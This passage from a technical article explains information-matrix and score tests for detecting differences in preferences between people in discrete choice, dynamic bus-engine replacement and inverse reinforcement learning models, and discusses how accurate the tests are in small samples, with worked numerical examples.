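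Let a person's constant differ from the average by ε, and let μ(X) be the mean of ε among people who face the attributes X over all their choices. If μ(X) is zero everywhere, the first derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the scale of ε is zero, as before. Otherwise, this derivative is μ(X) times the score for the constant, or μ(X) Σ_t e_t in the logit model. Economists then call ε a correlated random effect, or a fixed effect if they place no restriction on μ.

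If the analyst knows the form of μ, testing for it is a regular problem with a detectable effect of order n^(−1/2). For instance, the analyst can add each person's average x over all questions to the logit model and test its coefficient. A test against every possible μ would have to check that Σ_t e_t averages zero at every value of X, which amounts to infinitely many conditions. In *LM Test of Neglected Correlated Random Effects and Its Application*, Hahn, Moon and Snider (2017) extend the score test to correlated effects and find that the ordinary test against uncorrelated effects has a max-min type of optimality. A max-min test makes its lowest power over a set of alternatives as high as possible, so the result supports using the ordinary test when the analyst does not know how the effects depend on X.

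Hahn, Moon and Snider also apply the idea to games with more than one equilibrium, and propose a specification test for a class of two-step estimators of such games. If identical firms play different equilibria in different markets, their choices vary for a reason the analyst does not observe, and a model with one equilibrium neglects this variation.

Hahn, Moon and Shi study the power of the ordinary test when both kinds of effect are present. They let μ(X) shrink at rate n^(−1/2) and the remaining, unrelated variation at rate n^(−1/4). In nonlinear models the test generally has power against both. In the linear model it cannot detect a μ(X) that small, but it can detect one of order n^(−1/4).

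Their formulas imply that the cross-product test for logit behaves as it does in the linear case. A mean effect μ changes each residual's average in proportion to μ, so it changes the products only in proportion to μ². Any first-order power must come from the single-choice terms, which vanish when p = 0.5. It is therefore better to test directly for a suspected link between preferences and options, as in the average-x example, and to use the cross-products to look for other variation.

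Hahn, Moon and Shi suggest a second test, for use after a rejection, to check whether the variation has distorted the estimates. It uses the covariance between a person's contribution to White's matrix and that person's score. In a logit model whose constant varies, this covariance is the expected value of Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t)(1 − 2p_t)x_t. If it is zero, small random variation leaves the estimates unbiased in large samples. In the 0.8/0.2 example it is zero because p = 0.5, and the pooled estimate is correct for the population average, although it would be a poor prediction for any individual.

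### Outcomes that belong to pairs of agents

Some outcomes belong to two agents at once, such as whether two firms do business with each other. An unusually active firm raises the chance of a link in every pair it belongs to, so the residuals of those pairs are correlated. Hahn, Moon and Shi adapt the Breusch–Pagan test to such data. Let e_ij be the score for the model's constant in the pair (i, j), which in a logit model is the residual. When the outcome has no direction, the main part of their statistic for N agents is

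N^(−3/2) Σ_i Σ_{j≠k} e_ij e_ik.

Each product combines two pairs that share agent i. With 50 agents, there are 1,225 outcomes but 58,800 distinct products. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 2σ⁴, where σ² is the variance of e_ij.

When direction matters, as in exports from one country to another, the test adds two such sums. One multiplies outcomes that share a sender, and the other multiplies outcomes that share a receiver. The variance is then 4σ⁴. This is close to a panel test in which both people and occasions have effects. In a survey where everyone answers the same questions, the second sum would multiply different people's residuals on the same question, and would respond if the utility function fitted that question badly.

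The two sums are uncorrelated, and each is normal in large samples. This does not imply that they are jointly normal, although Honda had concluded that it did for the linear panel model. Hahn, Moon and Shi prove joint normality by arranging the products into a martingale difference sequence, in which each term has mean zero given the earlier ones. They also show that, as the number of agents grows, the analyst need not adjust the variance to account for estimating the parameters.

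The derivation assumes that the agents' effects are independent draws from one distribution, unrelated to the covariates, and that the effects of both agents add to the model's constant. Given these effects and the covariates, the outcomes of different pairs must be independent. The large-sample results also require the scores e_ij to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across pairs under the null, with a finite fourth moment. The i.i.d. requirement is demanding when the covariates describe the agents, because pairs that share a firm then share its size and location, which affect the variance of all their residuals in a logit model.

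## How does the test extend to sequences of decisions and demonstrations?

Many choices affect later ones, unlike the survey answers in the previous sections, which have no effect on the next question. For example, a company that replaces an engine this year is less likely to need a new one next year, and it can take this into account when deciding. Economists describe such behaviour with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose repeatedly and consider how each choice affects later states. The information-matrix test extends to these models with one new term in its formula.

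### Rust's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In each period, Zurcher either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. Replacement is expensive, but an old engine costs more to maintain than a new one.

Let s be the state of the engine, such as its mileage, and let u(a, s; θ) be the immediate utility of action a. The value of an action also includes what it leads to:

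v(a, s; θ) = u(a, s; θ) + δ E[V(s′; θ) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period. V(s; θ) is the expected value of being in state s and choosing well from then on. If each action's utility also has a random error of the kind that produces a logit model, then, up to a constant,

V(s; θ) = log Σ_a exp v(a, s; θ),

and the probability of action a is exp v(a, s; θ) divided by the sum of that expression over all actions. As Shum, in *Lecture notes*, explains, a model without the errors would have Zurcher replace every engine at the same cutoff mileage. It could not explain why he replaced one engine at 20,000 miles and kept another.

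V and v depend on each other, so the analyst has to find values that satisfy both equations, known as a fixed point. To estimate θ, Rust's nested fixed point algorithm solves for the fixed point again at every value of θ it tries.

Shum treats the buses as homogeneous and independent, which is the null hypothesis of the test. One man makes all the decisions, so the buses take the place of people in the test. The parameters might vary across buses because some engines are harder to replace than others.

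In a simplified version, an engine is either new or old. Maintenance costs 2.20 per period for an old engine and nothing for a new one, replacement costs R = 3.65, and δ = 0.9. If the engine is replaced, the bus has a new engine in the next period; otherwise it has an old one. The fixed point gives a replacement probability of 10% for a new engine and 50% for an old one.

### The contribution of one decision

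The log-likelihood of choosing action a in state s is v_a − log Σ_j exp v_j. Let E and Var denote the mean and variance over the available actions, using the fitted probabilities. Differentiating once gives the score, and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

score = ∇v_a − E∇v,

Hessian = ∇²v_a − E∇²v − Var(∇v).

The decision's contribution to White's matrix is therefore

(∇v_a − E∇v)(∇v_a − E∇v)′ − Var(∇v) + ∇²v_a − E∇²v.

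In a static logit model with linear utility, ∇v is the vector of attributes x and ∇²v is zero, so the first two terms give the earlier formula for the multinomial logit test. In a dynamic model, the last two terms remain even if u is linear in θ, because V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and is therefore curved in θ. If θ varies across people, this curvature changes the average value of each action, and the last two terms measure whether choices reflect that change.

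Under the null, the term ∇²v_a − E∇²v has mean zero on its own, so a test that omits it and recomputes the variance is still valid in large samples, but it is no longer the score test for variation in θ.

### Differentiating the fixed point

The analyst can obtain the derivatives of v by differentiating both sides of the two equations. The first derivatives satisfy

∇V(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) ∇v(a, s), with ∇v(a, s) = ∇u(a, s) + δ E[∇V(s′) | s, a].

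The second derivatives satisfy

∇²V(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) ∇²v(a, s) + Var(∇v), with ∇²v(a, s) = ∇²u(a, s) + δ E[∇²V(s′) | s, a].

Once the model is fitted, the probabilities p are known, so these equations are linear. With a finite number of states, both sets share the matrix I − δP, where P contains the transition probabilities between states under the fitted choices. The analyst solves one linear system for each parameter and one for each pair of parameters.

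The score test needs only the fixed point of the single-parameter fit. Fitting a mixture model requires much more work, because V has to satisfy a separate fixed point for each type at every trial value of the parameters. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) develops an estimator for mixtures with a finite number of types.

In the two-state example, suppose only the replacement cost R may vary. The derivative of V with respect to R is minus the expected discounted number of future replacements, which is 3.382 for a bus with a new engine and 3.676 for one with an old engine. Counting any replacement today, the expected discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 3.382 = 4.044 if the engine is replaced now and 0.9 × 3.676 = 3.309 if it is kept. A small increase in R therefore lowers the log-odds of replacement by 0.735 per unit. The effect is smaller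 than the one-per-unit effect in a static model because a replacement today makes another one soon less likely.

Let y = 1 if Zurcher replaces the engine and y = 0 if he keeps it, and let q be the fitted probability of replacement. The decision contributes the residual, y − q, multiplied by a number that depends on the state.

| Engine | q | Multiplier from the first two terms | Multiplier from the last two terms | Total |
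|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Old | 0.50 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

For an old engine, q is one half, so the first two terms cancel, as they did for a single binary choice in a survey. The last two terms remain but are small.

### From one decision to a history

The score for a bus's whole history is the sum of the scores s_t of its separate decisions. Its contribution to White's matrix is

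Σ_t (contribution of decision t) + Σ_{t≠r} s_t s_r′,

where the second sum contains the within-person cross-products of the previous section. If one bus is unusually expensive to re-engine, Zurcher replaces its engine less often than the model predicts at every age, and the products for that bus tend to be positive.

The probabilities of moving between states also enter the likelihood, but they drop out of the derivatives if they do not depend on θ. The states depend on earlier choices, but under the null each decision's score still has mean zero given the current state and everything that came before. The cross-products therefore also have mean zero, provided that the model includes every way in which past choices affect later ones.

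### When habit looks like taste

Economists call such an effect of past choices state dependence. If the model leaves it out, the test can wrongly indicate variation between people. In the two-question example of the previous section, half the people choose A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, so 68% give the same answer twice. In a second population, people are identical and have a habit. They choose A or B with equal probability the first time, then repeat that choice with probability 0.68. The two populations produce the same pairs of answers in the same proportions, so two choices per person cannot distinguish them.

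Three choices per person can, as the table of percentages shows.

| Sequences of three choices | Two types, no habit | Identical people with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or BBB | 52 | 46 |
| AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA | 32 | 44 |
| ABA or BAB | 16 | 10 |

If people differ only in their preferences, every order of the same choices is equally likely, so AAB is as common as ABA. Habit makes people switch less often, so AAB becomes about twice as common as ABA.

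An analyst who suspects a habit can add each person's last choice to the model as an explanatory variable. This prevents the false alarm, but the new variable also absorbs real variation between people. In the population of two types without a habit, the pooled fit estimates that a previous choice of A raises the log-odds of choosing A again by 1.51, although the true effect is zero.

The cross-products also change. If the analyst takes the first observed choice as given and models the later ones, the estimated habit effect overcorrects for the similarity between neighbouring choices, so the product of neighbouring residuals now averages −0.021. Residuals further apart still have a positive average product of 0.037. With two modelled choices per person, the only product is negative on average, so a one-sided test for variation in the constant will rarely reject. With four, the six products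 sum to +0.048 on average.

### The first observed state

Part of the evidence in this example is in the first observed choice. Of the people who start with A, 80% belong to the type that prefers A. If the analyst could treat the first choice as an outcome with a fitted probability of one half, the products from a first choice and two later ones would sum to +0.037 on average, instead of −0.021.

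This requires a model of how people reached their first observed state. The model is easy to write if the data begin with a person's first choice or a bus's original engine. Often the data begin later, and the first observed state depends on earlier, unrecorded choices, which depended on the person's type. This is the initial conditions problem. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, note that the data alone do not reveal the joint distribution of types and initial states, and that a wrong assumption about it can seriously bias the estimates.

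The problem does not affect the size of the score test. If everyone has the same parameters, the first state contains no information about them, and the analyst can take it as given. But if people differ, a person's parameters are correlated with the first state, as in the correlated random effects of the previous section, and the test may have less power than one would calculate by assuming independent effects.

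### Histories that cancel the individual effect

Aguirregabiria and colleagues avoid both difficulties by comparing histories that are equally informative about a person's type. Among people who start with B, for example, one can compare those who then choose B, A, A with those who choose A, B, A. Both sequences contain two As and end in A. Without a habit, each type of person is equally likely to produce either sequence, whatever the mix of types and however type is related to the starting choice. With the habit described above, the first sequence is 4.5 times as common as the second. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.51, which is the effect of the last choice on the log-odds.

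The starting choice, the final choice and the number of As together form a sufficient statistic for the individual effect. Among histories that share these three values, the probability of each history does not depend on the person's type. The analyst can therefore estimate the habit by maximising the likelihood conditional on the statistic, without assuming anything about how types are distributed.

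In a forward-looking model, a person's type also affects V, the value of future states. If the last choice is the only state variable, the future depends only on what the person chooses now. The future value then adds to the person's constant, so the same comparison works.

For bus engines the state is the engine's age, which continues to matter after the current decision. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that their method then reveals nothing about the effect of age in a two-action model, unless maintenance costs stop changing at some age. Suppose they stop changing at age three, and compare two buses with new engines:

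- Zurcher keeps the first engine at ages zero and one, replaces it at age two and keeps the next one for four periods.
- He keeps the second engine at ages zero, one and two, replaces it at age three and keeps the next one for three periods.

The two histories contain the same decisions at ages zero and one, but the first contains a replacement at age two and a decision to keep at age three, while the second contains the reverse. The logarithm of their relative frequency is therefore the log-odds of keeping an engine at age three minus the log-odds of keeping one at age two. Since costs are constant from age three onwards, the future value is the same in both cases and cancels, leaving only the change in maintenance cost.

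The method allows each bus to have its own constant and each decision-maker to have their own discount factor. It does not allow the effect of age to vary between buses, because the individual effect would then interact with the state and the comparison would fail. The score test covers that kind of variation.

### Testing the common-parameter model

When the constants vary, the conditional estimate remains consistent but the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate usually does not. Aguirregabiria and colleagues therefore compare the two with a Hausman test, using the same formula as McFadden and Hausman's test for a removed option. For a single coefficient, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom under the null in large samples.

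Aguirregabiria and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 buses for each of four populations. Maintenance cost rose by 1 with each period of age up to age three, and the discount factor was 0.95. Only the replacement cost could vary between buses. They ran the test on three windows of the data. The first two begin with new engines. The third begins in period 8, so its first state already reflects the bus's replacement cost. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the 5% test rejected a common replacement cost. It also gives the average maximum-likelihood estimate of the rise in maintenance cost, whose true value is 1.

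| Replacement cost | Periods 1–7 | Periods 1–14 | Periods 8–21 | Average estimate, periods 1–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for every bus | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| 8 for half, 9 for half | 5.7 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Normal, mean 8, standard deviation 2 | 77.7 | 100 | 100 | 0.58 |
| 4.5 for half, 9 for half | 82.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.53 |

The test's size is close to 5% in every window, including the one that starts late. Large variation biases the common-parameter estimate badly, probably because most engines that reach an old age are expensive to replace. Replacement then seems to depend less on age than it does. The conditional estimate has almost no bias in any population.

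When replacement costs were 8 and 9, the Hausman test had little power because the bias in the common-parameter estimate was only 0.04 to 0.05, while the conditional estimate had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14. The test detects variation only through the bias it causes in a coefficient, so it can miss variation that leaves the coefficient almost unchanged. A score test checks for the variation directly and uses every history, but it relies on a correct model of state dependence. The simulations did not include a score test, so they do not show how much power it would have gained.

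Aguirregabiria and colleagues also used the conditional estimate to check a mixture of two types. When there were two types, the 5% test rejected this mixture in 4.4% to 6.5% of samples. When replacement costs were normally distributed, it rejected the mixture in 4.2% of samples for periods 1–7, 30.8% for periods 1–14, and 51.5% for periods 8–21. An analyst can therefore use the same comparison after fitting a mixture, but the test may miss a mixture with the wrong shape when histories are short.

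The test was then applied to 104 of Rust's buses, with decisions treated as annual and time since the last replacement used in place of mileage. Zurcher never replaced the engine in 45 of the buses, and those histories contribute nothing to the conditional estimate. The remaining 59 buses gave an estimate of 1.70 for the change in maintenance cost at age three, with a standard error of 1.02. The common-parameter estimates were between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on how maintenance cost was assumed to rise with age. The difference is large, but with so few buses the test did not reject a common parameter, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.22. A two-type mixture always converged to a single type, even with thousands of starting values.

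### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Computer scientists study a similar problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, such as recordings of people driving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two fields together. It cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each state.

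*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular version of inverse reinforcement learning. It models the demonstrator as maximising total reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices, so that it can treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. Its equations for values and choice probabilities are the same as those of Rust's model with logit errors. The formula for one decision therefore applies without change, with demonstrators in place of buses. The null hypothesis is that all demonstrators have the same reward function.

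*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) uses a model that fits Chesher's alternative exactly. Demonstrator i has reward weights θ* + ε_i, where θ* is common to everyone and ε_i is that person's deviation. The paper interprets the deviations as mistakes about the true reward, but the test would give the same result if they were real differences in what people want.

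Demonstrators can also behave differently because some are more patient than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors. An analyst who assumes a single discount factor could wrongly reject a common θ for such experts.

### Comparing feature totals

The test becomes simpler if each action leads to a known next state, everyone starts in the same place, and there is no discounting. Suppose the reward for each step is θ′φ, where φ is a vector of features of that step, and let F be the total of φ over a whole demonstration. Gleave and Toyer show that the probability of a feasible demonstration is then

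exp(θ′F) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ′F) over all feasible demonstrations. This is a multinomial logit model in which the options are entire demonstrations and the attributes are their feature totals. The score is F − E[F], the Hessian is −Var(F), and

H + ss′ = (F − E[F])(F − E[F])′ − Var(F),

with both moments computed from the fitted model. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, E[F] equals the average total in the data. The test therefore compares the covariance matrix of the feature totals across demonstrations with the covariance matrix that the model predicts.

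Suppose 100 drivers each make one trip with eight forks. At each fork they choose between a scenic road and a plain one, and their choice doesn't affect later forks. The only feature is whether a road is scenic. The drivers take four scenic roads on average, so the estimate of θ is zero, and the model predicts that each driver chooses each road with probability one half. Each fork then contributes ¼ to the variance of the number of scenic roads a driver takes, so the fitted variance is 2.

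If the observed variance is 3, the average of H + s² is 3 − 2 = 1. Under the null, the squared deviation of one driver's total from 4 has a variance of 7, so the average over 100 drivers has a standard error of √(7/100), or 0.26. The observed average is 3.8 standard errors above zero, so the test rejects a common θ. When θ varies only slightly across drivers, the expected average is 3.5 times the variance of θ. An average of 1 therefore suggests that θ has a variance of about 0.29, or a standard deviation of about 0.53.

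The excess variance arises because some drivers take scenic roads at most of the forks and others at few of them. In this example, H + s² equals the sum of the cross-products of each driver's eight residuals, with each pair counted twice. One demonstration per person can therefore be enough if it contains several decisions. If a driver provides several trips, the analyst should add the trips' totals before squaring.

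This test is derived from Chesher's argument and the formula in Gleave and Toyer. Nobody appears to have published it or tried it on real demonstrations.

Some differences between demonstrators cannot appear in these totals. If every trip has the same start and destination, the net gain in altitude is the same on every route, so drivers who care about it to different degrees will behave identically and no test can distinguish them. Other differences affect behaviour only in states that the demonstrations never reach. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare outcomes, discussed in a later section, can avoid this second kind of ambiguity.

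### Chance and discounting

The simple comparison fails if chance affects what happens after an action. Suppose roadworks send half of the trips, at random, over two extra scenic roads. This adds 1 to the variance of the totals, so drivers with identical preferences would also have an observed variance of 3. If we compared this with the variance of 2 that comes from the drivers' own choices, we would mistake the random effect of the roadworks for differences in preferences.

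The formula for separate decisions avoids this mistake. Summing the scores ∇v_a − E∇v over a trip gives the feature total minus its expected value at the start, minus every change in the expected total that was due to chance. In the example, this removes the effect of the roadworks and leaves only the eight residuals.

Gleave and Toyer warn against another shortcut, multiplying the simple formula for a demonstration by the probabilities of the chance events. In the resulting model, demonstrators can partly choose how chance events turn out, so they take too many risks. Data from cautious demonstrators could then violate the information-matrix equality even if all the demonstrators had the same reward function.

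Discounting causes a different problem. Gleave and Toyer define a discounted likelihood that raises the probability of the choice at time t to the power δ^t, so that later choices count for less. They point out that this likelihood is not a proper probability distribution. The proof of the information-matrix equality therefore no longer applies. For the choice at time t, discounting multiplies the Hessian by δ^t but the outer product of the score by δ^(2t).

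With δ = 0.9 and eight forks, identical drivers would have an expected squared score of 1.07 and an expected negative Hessian of 1.42. The gap of −0.35 would make a one-sided test miss some real variation, and could make White's two-sided test reject when drivers are identical. The analyst should compute the test from the ordinary likelihood, which weights every observed choice equally and uses the discount factor only in V. The discounted fit still gives a consistent estimate of θ when the model is correct, so the analyst can use that estimate in the test if they apply the C(α) projection.

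## How is the statistic computed, and when can its p-value be trusted?

After fitting the single-parameter model, an analyst can compute White's statistic from one least-squares regression. This version of the test rejects correct models far too often. In one set of simulations, it rejected them more than half the time, even with 1,600 people. This happens because of how the regression estimates the statistic's variance, and other ways of computing the test remove most of the excess rejections.

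### The nR² regression

Bera and Lee credit the regression version to papers by Chesher in 1983 and Tony Lancaster in 1984. The steps are:

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, and compute each person's score s and matrix H + ss′ at the estimate. If people make several choices, add up each person's scores and Hessians before forming ss′.
2. Give each person one row of data, containing the k elements of the score and the k(k + 1)/2 distinct elements of the matrix.
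3. Drop any matrix column that is a linear combination of the other columns.
4. Regress a column of ones on the remaining columns, without a constant.
5. Multiply the uncentred R² by the number of people, n, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of matrix columns that remain.

The R² is uncentred because the dependent variable, a column of ones, has no variation around its mean. It divides the explained sum of squares by the total sum of squares around zero, which is n, so nR² equals the explained sum of squares.

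For the 200 travellers, the two columns are x(y − p) and x²(y − p)(1 − 2p). The regression gives nR² = 3.83, just below the 5% critical value of 3.84. The earlier calculation gave a standardised statistic of 1.90, or 3.62 when squared. Both methods divide the square of the same total, 12.7, by an estimate of its variance. The regression estimates the variance from the travellers' actual choices and gets 42.1, while the earlier calculation used the fitted probabilities and got 44.6.

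The score columns allow for the estimation of β. Let d be the vector of one person's matrix elements. In a correct model E[d] = 0 at every β, and differentiating this identity gives E[∇d] = −E[ds′]. An error in the estimate of β therefore shifts the average of d in proportion to the covariance between d and the score. The scores sum to zero at the estimate, so they explain none of the ones by themselves, but they reduce the variance in the statistic:

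nR² = (Σd)′ [Σdd′ − Σds′ (Σss′)⁻¹ Σsd′]⁻¹ (Σd).

Among the travellers, d and the score have a correlation of about −0.95. If we left out the score column, nR² would fall from 3.83 to 0.34. The identity also means we don't have to compute the third derivatives of the log-likelihood, which White's original variance formula requires.

Redundant columns are common in choice models. For example, an attribute that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so with one choice per person and a constant in the model, the column for the variance of that attribute's coefficient is identical to the column for its covariance with the constant. Wooldridge (1987), in *Specification Testing and Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, notes that an auxiliary regression of this kind still works when columns are redundant, if the analyst reduces the degrees of freedom. Nearly redundant columns cause more trouble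 because they make the matrix in brackets nearly singular, so small errors in it have large effects on its inverse.

The number of matrix elements grows roughly with the square of the number of coefficients, k, from 10 for four coefficients to 231 for the 21 in the vehicle model and 1,275 for fifty. If the regression has as many linearly independent columns as there are people, it fits the column of ones perfectly and nR² equals n, whatever people chose.

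### Why this version rejects too often

The elements of d contain squares of the score, so Σdd′ contains fourth powers. An average of fourth powers depends heavily on a few extreme observations, so the variance estimate is too small in a sample that lacks them.

In the earlier normal example, each person supplies one measurement with a known variance of 1, and d = e² − 1. If everyone has the same mean, the variance of d is exactly 2. The regression uses the sample average of d² instead of this exact value. The standard error of that average is 37% of its true value with 100 people and still 9% with 1,600.

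The errors in the variance are also correlated with the quantity under test. The table shows this for two samples of 100 people whose average squared deviations are equally far from 1, assuming that the measurements in each sample are approximately normally distributed.

| Average squared deviation | Statistic with the true variance | nR² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 1.25 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

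With the true variance, the test does not reject at the 5% level in either sample. The regression version rejects in the sample with too little spread, even though differences between people would produce too much spread. In the sample with too much spread, it understates the evidence. The regression version can therefore reject too many correct models and still have low power against heterogeneity.

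The regression must estimate a variance for every distinct matrix element and a covariance for every pair, so the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of coefficients. Four coefficients require 55 estimates, and ten require 1,540. Inverting the resulting covariance matrix gives the most weight to the combinations of elements with the smallest estimated variances. In a small sample, some of these variances are small only by chance.

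### How often it rejects a correct model

Davidson and MacKinnon measured the problem in a probit model with a constant and up to three other explanatory variables. They drew 2,000 samples of each size from a population in which the model was correct. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each version of the full test rejected the model at the nominal 5% level. The next subsection explains the artificial regression.

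| Coefficients | Version | 100 people | 400 people | 1,600 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nR² regression | 40.1 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
| 2 | Artificial regression | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | nR² regression | 79.5 | 47.5 | 25.3 |
| 3 | Artificial regression | 4.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | nR² regression | 98.3 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| 4 | Artificial regression | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

With four coefficients, the chi-squared distribution has nine degrees of freedom and therefore a mean of 9, but the average nR² was 35 in samples of 100 and still 22 in samples of 1,600. Davidson and MacKinnon concluded that nobody should use the nR² version for probit models, since most applications have more than four coefficients.

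Horowitz (1995), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, also calls White's test a well-known case in which the true size can be far from the nominal one, citing simulations by Taylor (1987) and Orme (1990). Chesher and Spady (1991), in *Asymptotic Expansions of the Information Matrix Test Statistic*, found the chi-squared approximation poor in models and sample sizes common in applied work. They attributed the worst results to versions that ignore what the model implies about the variance of the test statistic. They also derived more accurate approximations to the distribution of a version that uses this information.

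Restoring the third derivatives does not solve the problem in small samples. Dhaene and Hoorelbeke (2002), in *The Information Matrix Test with Bootstrap-Based Covariance Matrix Estimation*, simulated linear and probit models with two to five coefficients and 50 to 1,000 observations. White's original formula and the nR² version both rejected far too many correct models.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, compares about 30 tests for logistic regression, including the information-matrix test. Data are sparse when almost everyone has a different combination of explanatory variables, so the analyst cannot compare observed and fitted shares within groups of identical people. Ebrahim singles out five tests for combining high power with a correct size, and the information-matrix test is not among them.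 But the simulations measured power against omitted variables and interactions, with one outcome per person, so they do not show how well any of the tests would detect differences in preferences from repeated choices.

### Using the variances that the model implies

In a binary model, the variance of each choice is p(1 − p), so we can calculate the variance of d and its covariance with the score from the explanatory variables and fitted probabilities, without averaging fourth powers. Orme published this expected-information version, which statisticians also call the efficient score form, for binary data in 1988.

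The artificial regression of Davidson and MacKinnon carries out the same calculation. For a logit model, the dependent variable is the standardised residual

(y − p) / √(p(1 − p)),

and the explanatory variables are

√(p(1 − p)) x_j and √(p(1 − p)) (1 − 2p) x_j x_k,

with one column for each coefficient and one for each matrix element under test. The explained sum of squares is the test statistic. For the travellers it is 3.62, the square of the earlier 1.90. For any other binary model with P(y = 1) = F(x′β), the columns are F′x_j and F″x_j x_k, each divided by √(F(1 − F)).

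The artificial regression keeps the rejection rate close to 5% in the table above, but very large values of the statistic are still too common. With four coefficients and 1,600 people, a test at the 1% level rejected a correct model in 2.6% of samples. Someone who makes a choice the model gave a 1% probability has a standardised residual of almost 10, and one such person can have a large effect on the statistic if their x_j x_k is also large. Davidson and MacKinnon advise being suspicious of even this version unless the model has very few parameters or the sample is very large.

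The same idea works with more than two options. For a multinomial logit model, the analyst creates a row for each option available to each person. The dependent variable is (y_j − p_j)/√p_j, and each score column contains √p_j (x_j − x̄), where x̄ is the probability-weighted mean of x_j. To test the variance of one coefficient, the analyst adds the column √p_j (w_j − w̄), where w_j = (x_j − x̄)² and w̄ is its probability-weighted mean. Murphy (1994), in *Artificial regression based mis-specification tests for discrete choice models*, gives artificial regressions for general discrete choice models and expects them to behave better in small samples than the outer-product version.

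For repeated choices, the cross-product statistic Z described earlier uses the variances that the model implies. Wooldridge's 2002 statistic, which divides by the sum of each person's squared total, is closer to the nR² approach. It allows for more kinds of misspecification, but in a small sample it is likely to be less accurate when the logit model is correct.

Another artificial regression gives each observation two rows instead of one. In *A New Form of the Information Matrix Test*, Davidson and MacKinnon (1992) designed it to detect random parameter variation and found that it performed remarkably well in linear regressions. However, Dhaene and Hoorelbeke point out that it cannot be applied to discrete data, so it cannot be used for choice models.

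### Testing fewer elements

The analyst can also test only the matrix elements for the coefficients that seem most likely to vary, which leaves fewer variances and covariances to estimate. The regression must still include all the score columns, because the analyst has estimated all the coefficients.

Davidson and MacKinnon propose reducing the degrees of freedom another way, by testing only for departures that would bias the estimates. They regress each score column on the matrix columns and use the fitted values as the new test columns. This gives at most one test column per coefficient, so the test for a model with four coefficients has four degrees of freedom instead of nine. In one example with unequal error variances, large-sample theory predicted a rise in power from 52% to 64%. In simulated samples of 1,600 observations, power rose from 53% to 61%.

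The gain depends on the pattern of variation. When only one variance or covariance parameter was nonzero, the reduced test could lose more than half of the signal, and in those cases the full test had more power. The reduced test is also unsuitable for detecting differences between people that leave the pooled estimate unbiased, as in the population where half choose A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2.

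Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, reduce the matrix to a few summary numbers. As before, let A be the average of −H and B the average of ss′. In a correct model, A⁻¹B tends to the identity matrix. The trace of A⁻¹B does not depend on the units of the explanatory variables, unlike the trace of B − A. For example, measuring travel time in minutes instead of hours would multiply its diagonal element in B − A by 3,600.

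The table shows results from a simulated logistic regression with four coefficients and 16,000 observations. It gives the percentage of 10,000 samples in which tests at the 5% level rejected the correct model. One column is for tests that use third derivatives in the variance, and the other is for tests that use the outer-product shortcut of Chesher and Lancaster.

| Quantity tested | Degrees of freedom | Third derivatives | Outer-product shortcut |
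|---|---|---|---|
| All elements, without redundant combinations | Up to 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Each diagonal element of A⁻¹B | 4 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Log of the average diagonal element of A⁻¹B | 1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Log of the ratio of the traces of A⁻¹B and B⁻¹A | 1 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Logs of the average diagonal elements of A⁻¹B and B⁻¹A, jointly | 2 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Average diagonal elements of A⁻¹B and B⁻¹A, jointly | 2 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

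The two joint tests at the bottom performed worst despite having few degrees of freedom. A likely reason is that A⁻¹B and B⁻¹A deviate from the identity by nearly equal and opposite amounts when A is close to B. The two averages then contain almost the same information, so their covariance matrix is close to singular.

Golden and colleagues also fitted a wrong model that omitted two relevant terms and included an irrelevant variable. It had almost the same log-likelihood as the correct model, so comparing fit would not have revealed the mistake. With third derivatives, all six tests distinguished the two models almost perfectly in samples of more than 4,000. With the outer-product shortcut, only the test of all elements did well at every sample size, while the others performed poorly below about 15,000. These results are for an error in the utility function, so power against heterogeneity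 between people could be quite different.

A summary number can also hide variation, since an average of the diagonal elements may be close to one because some are above one and others below. If the analyst has particular coefficients in mind, it is better to test those directly.

### The parametric bootstrap

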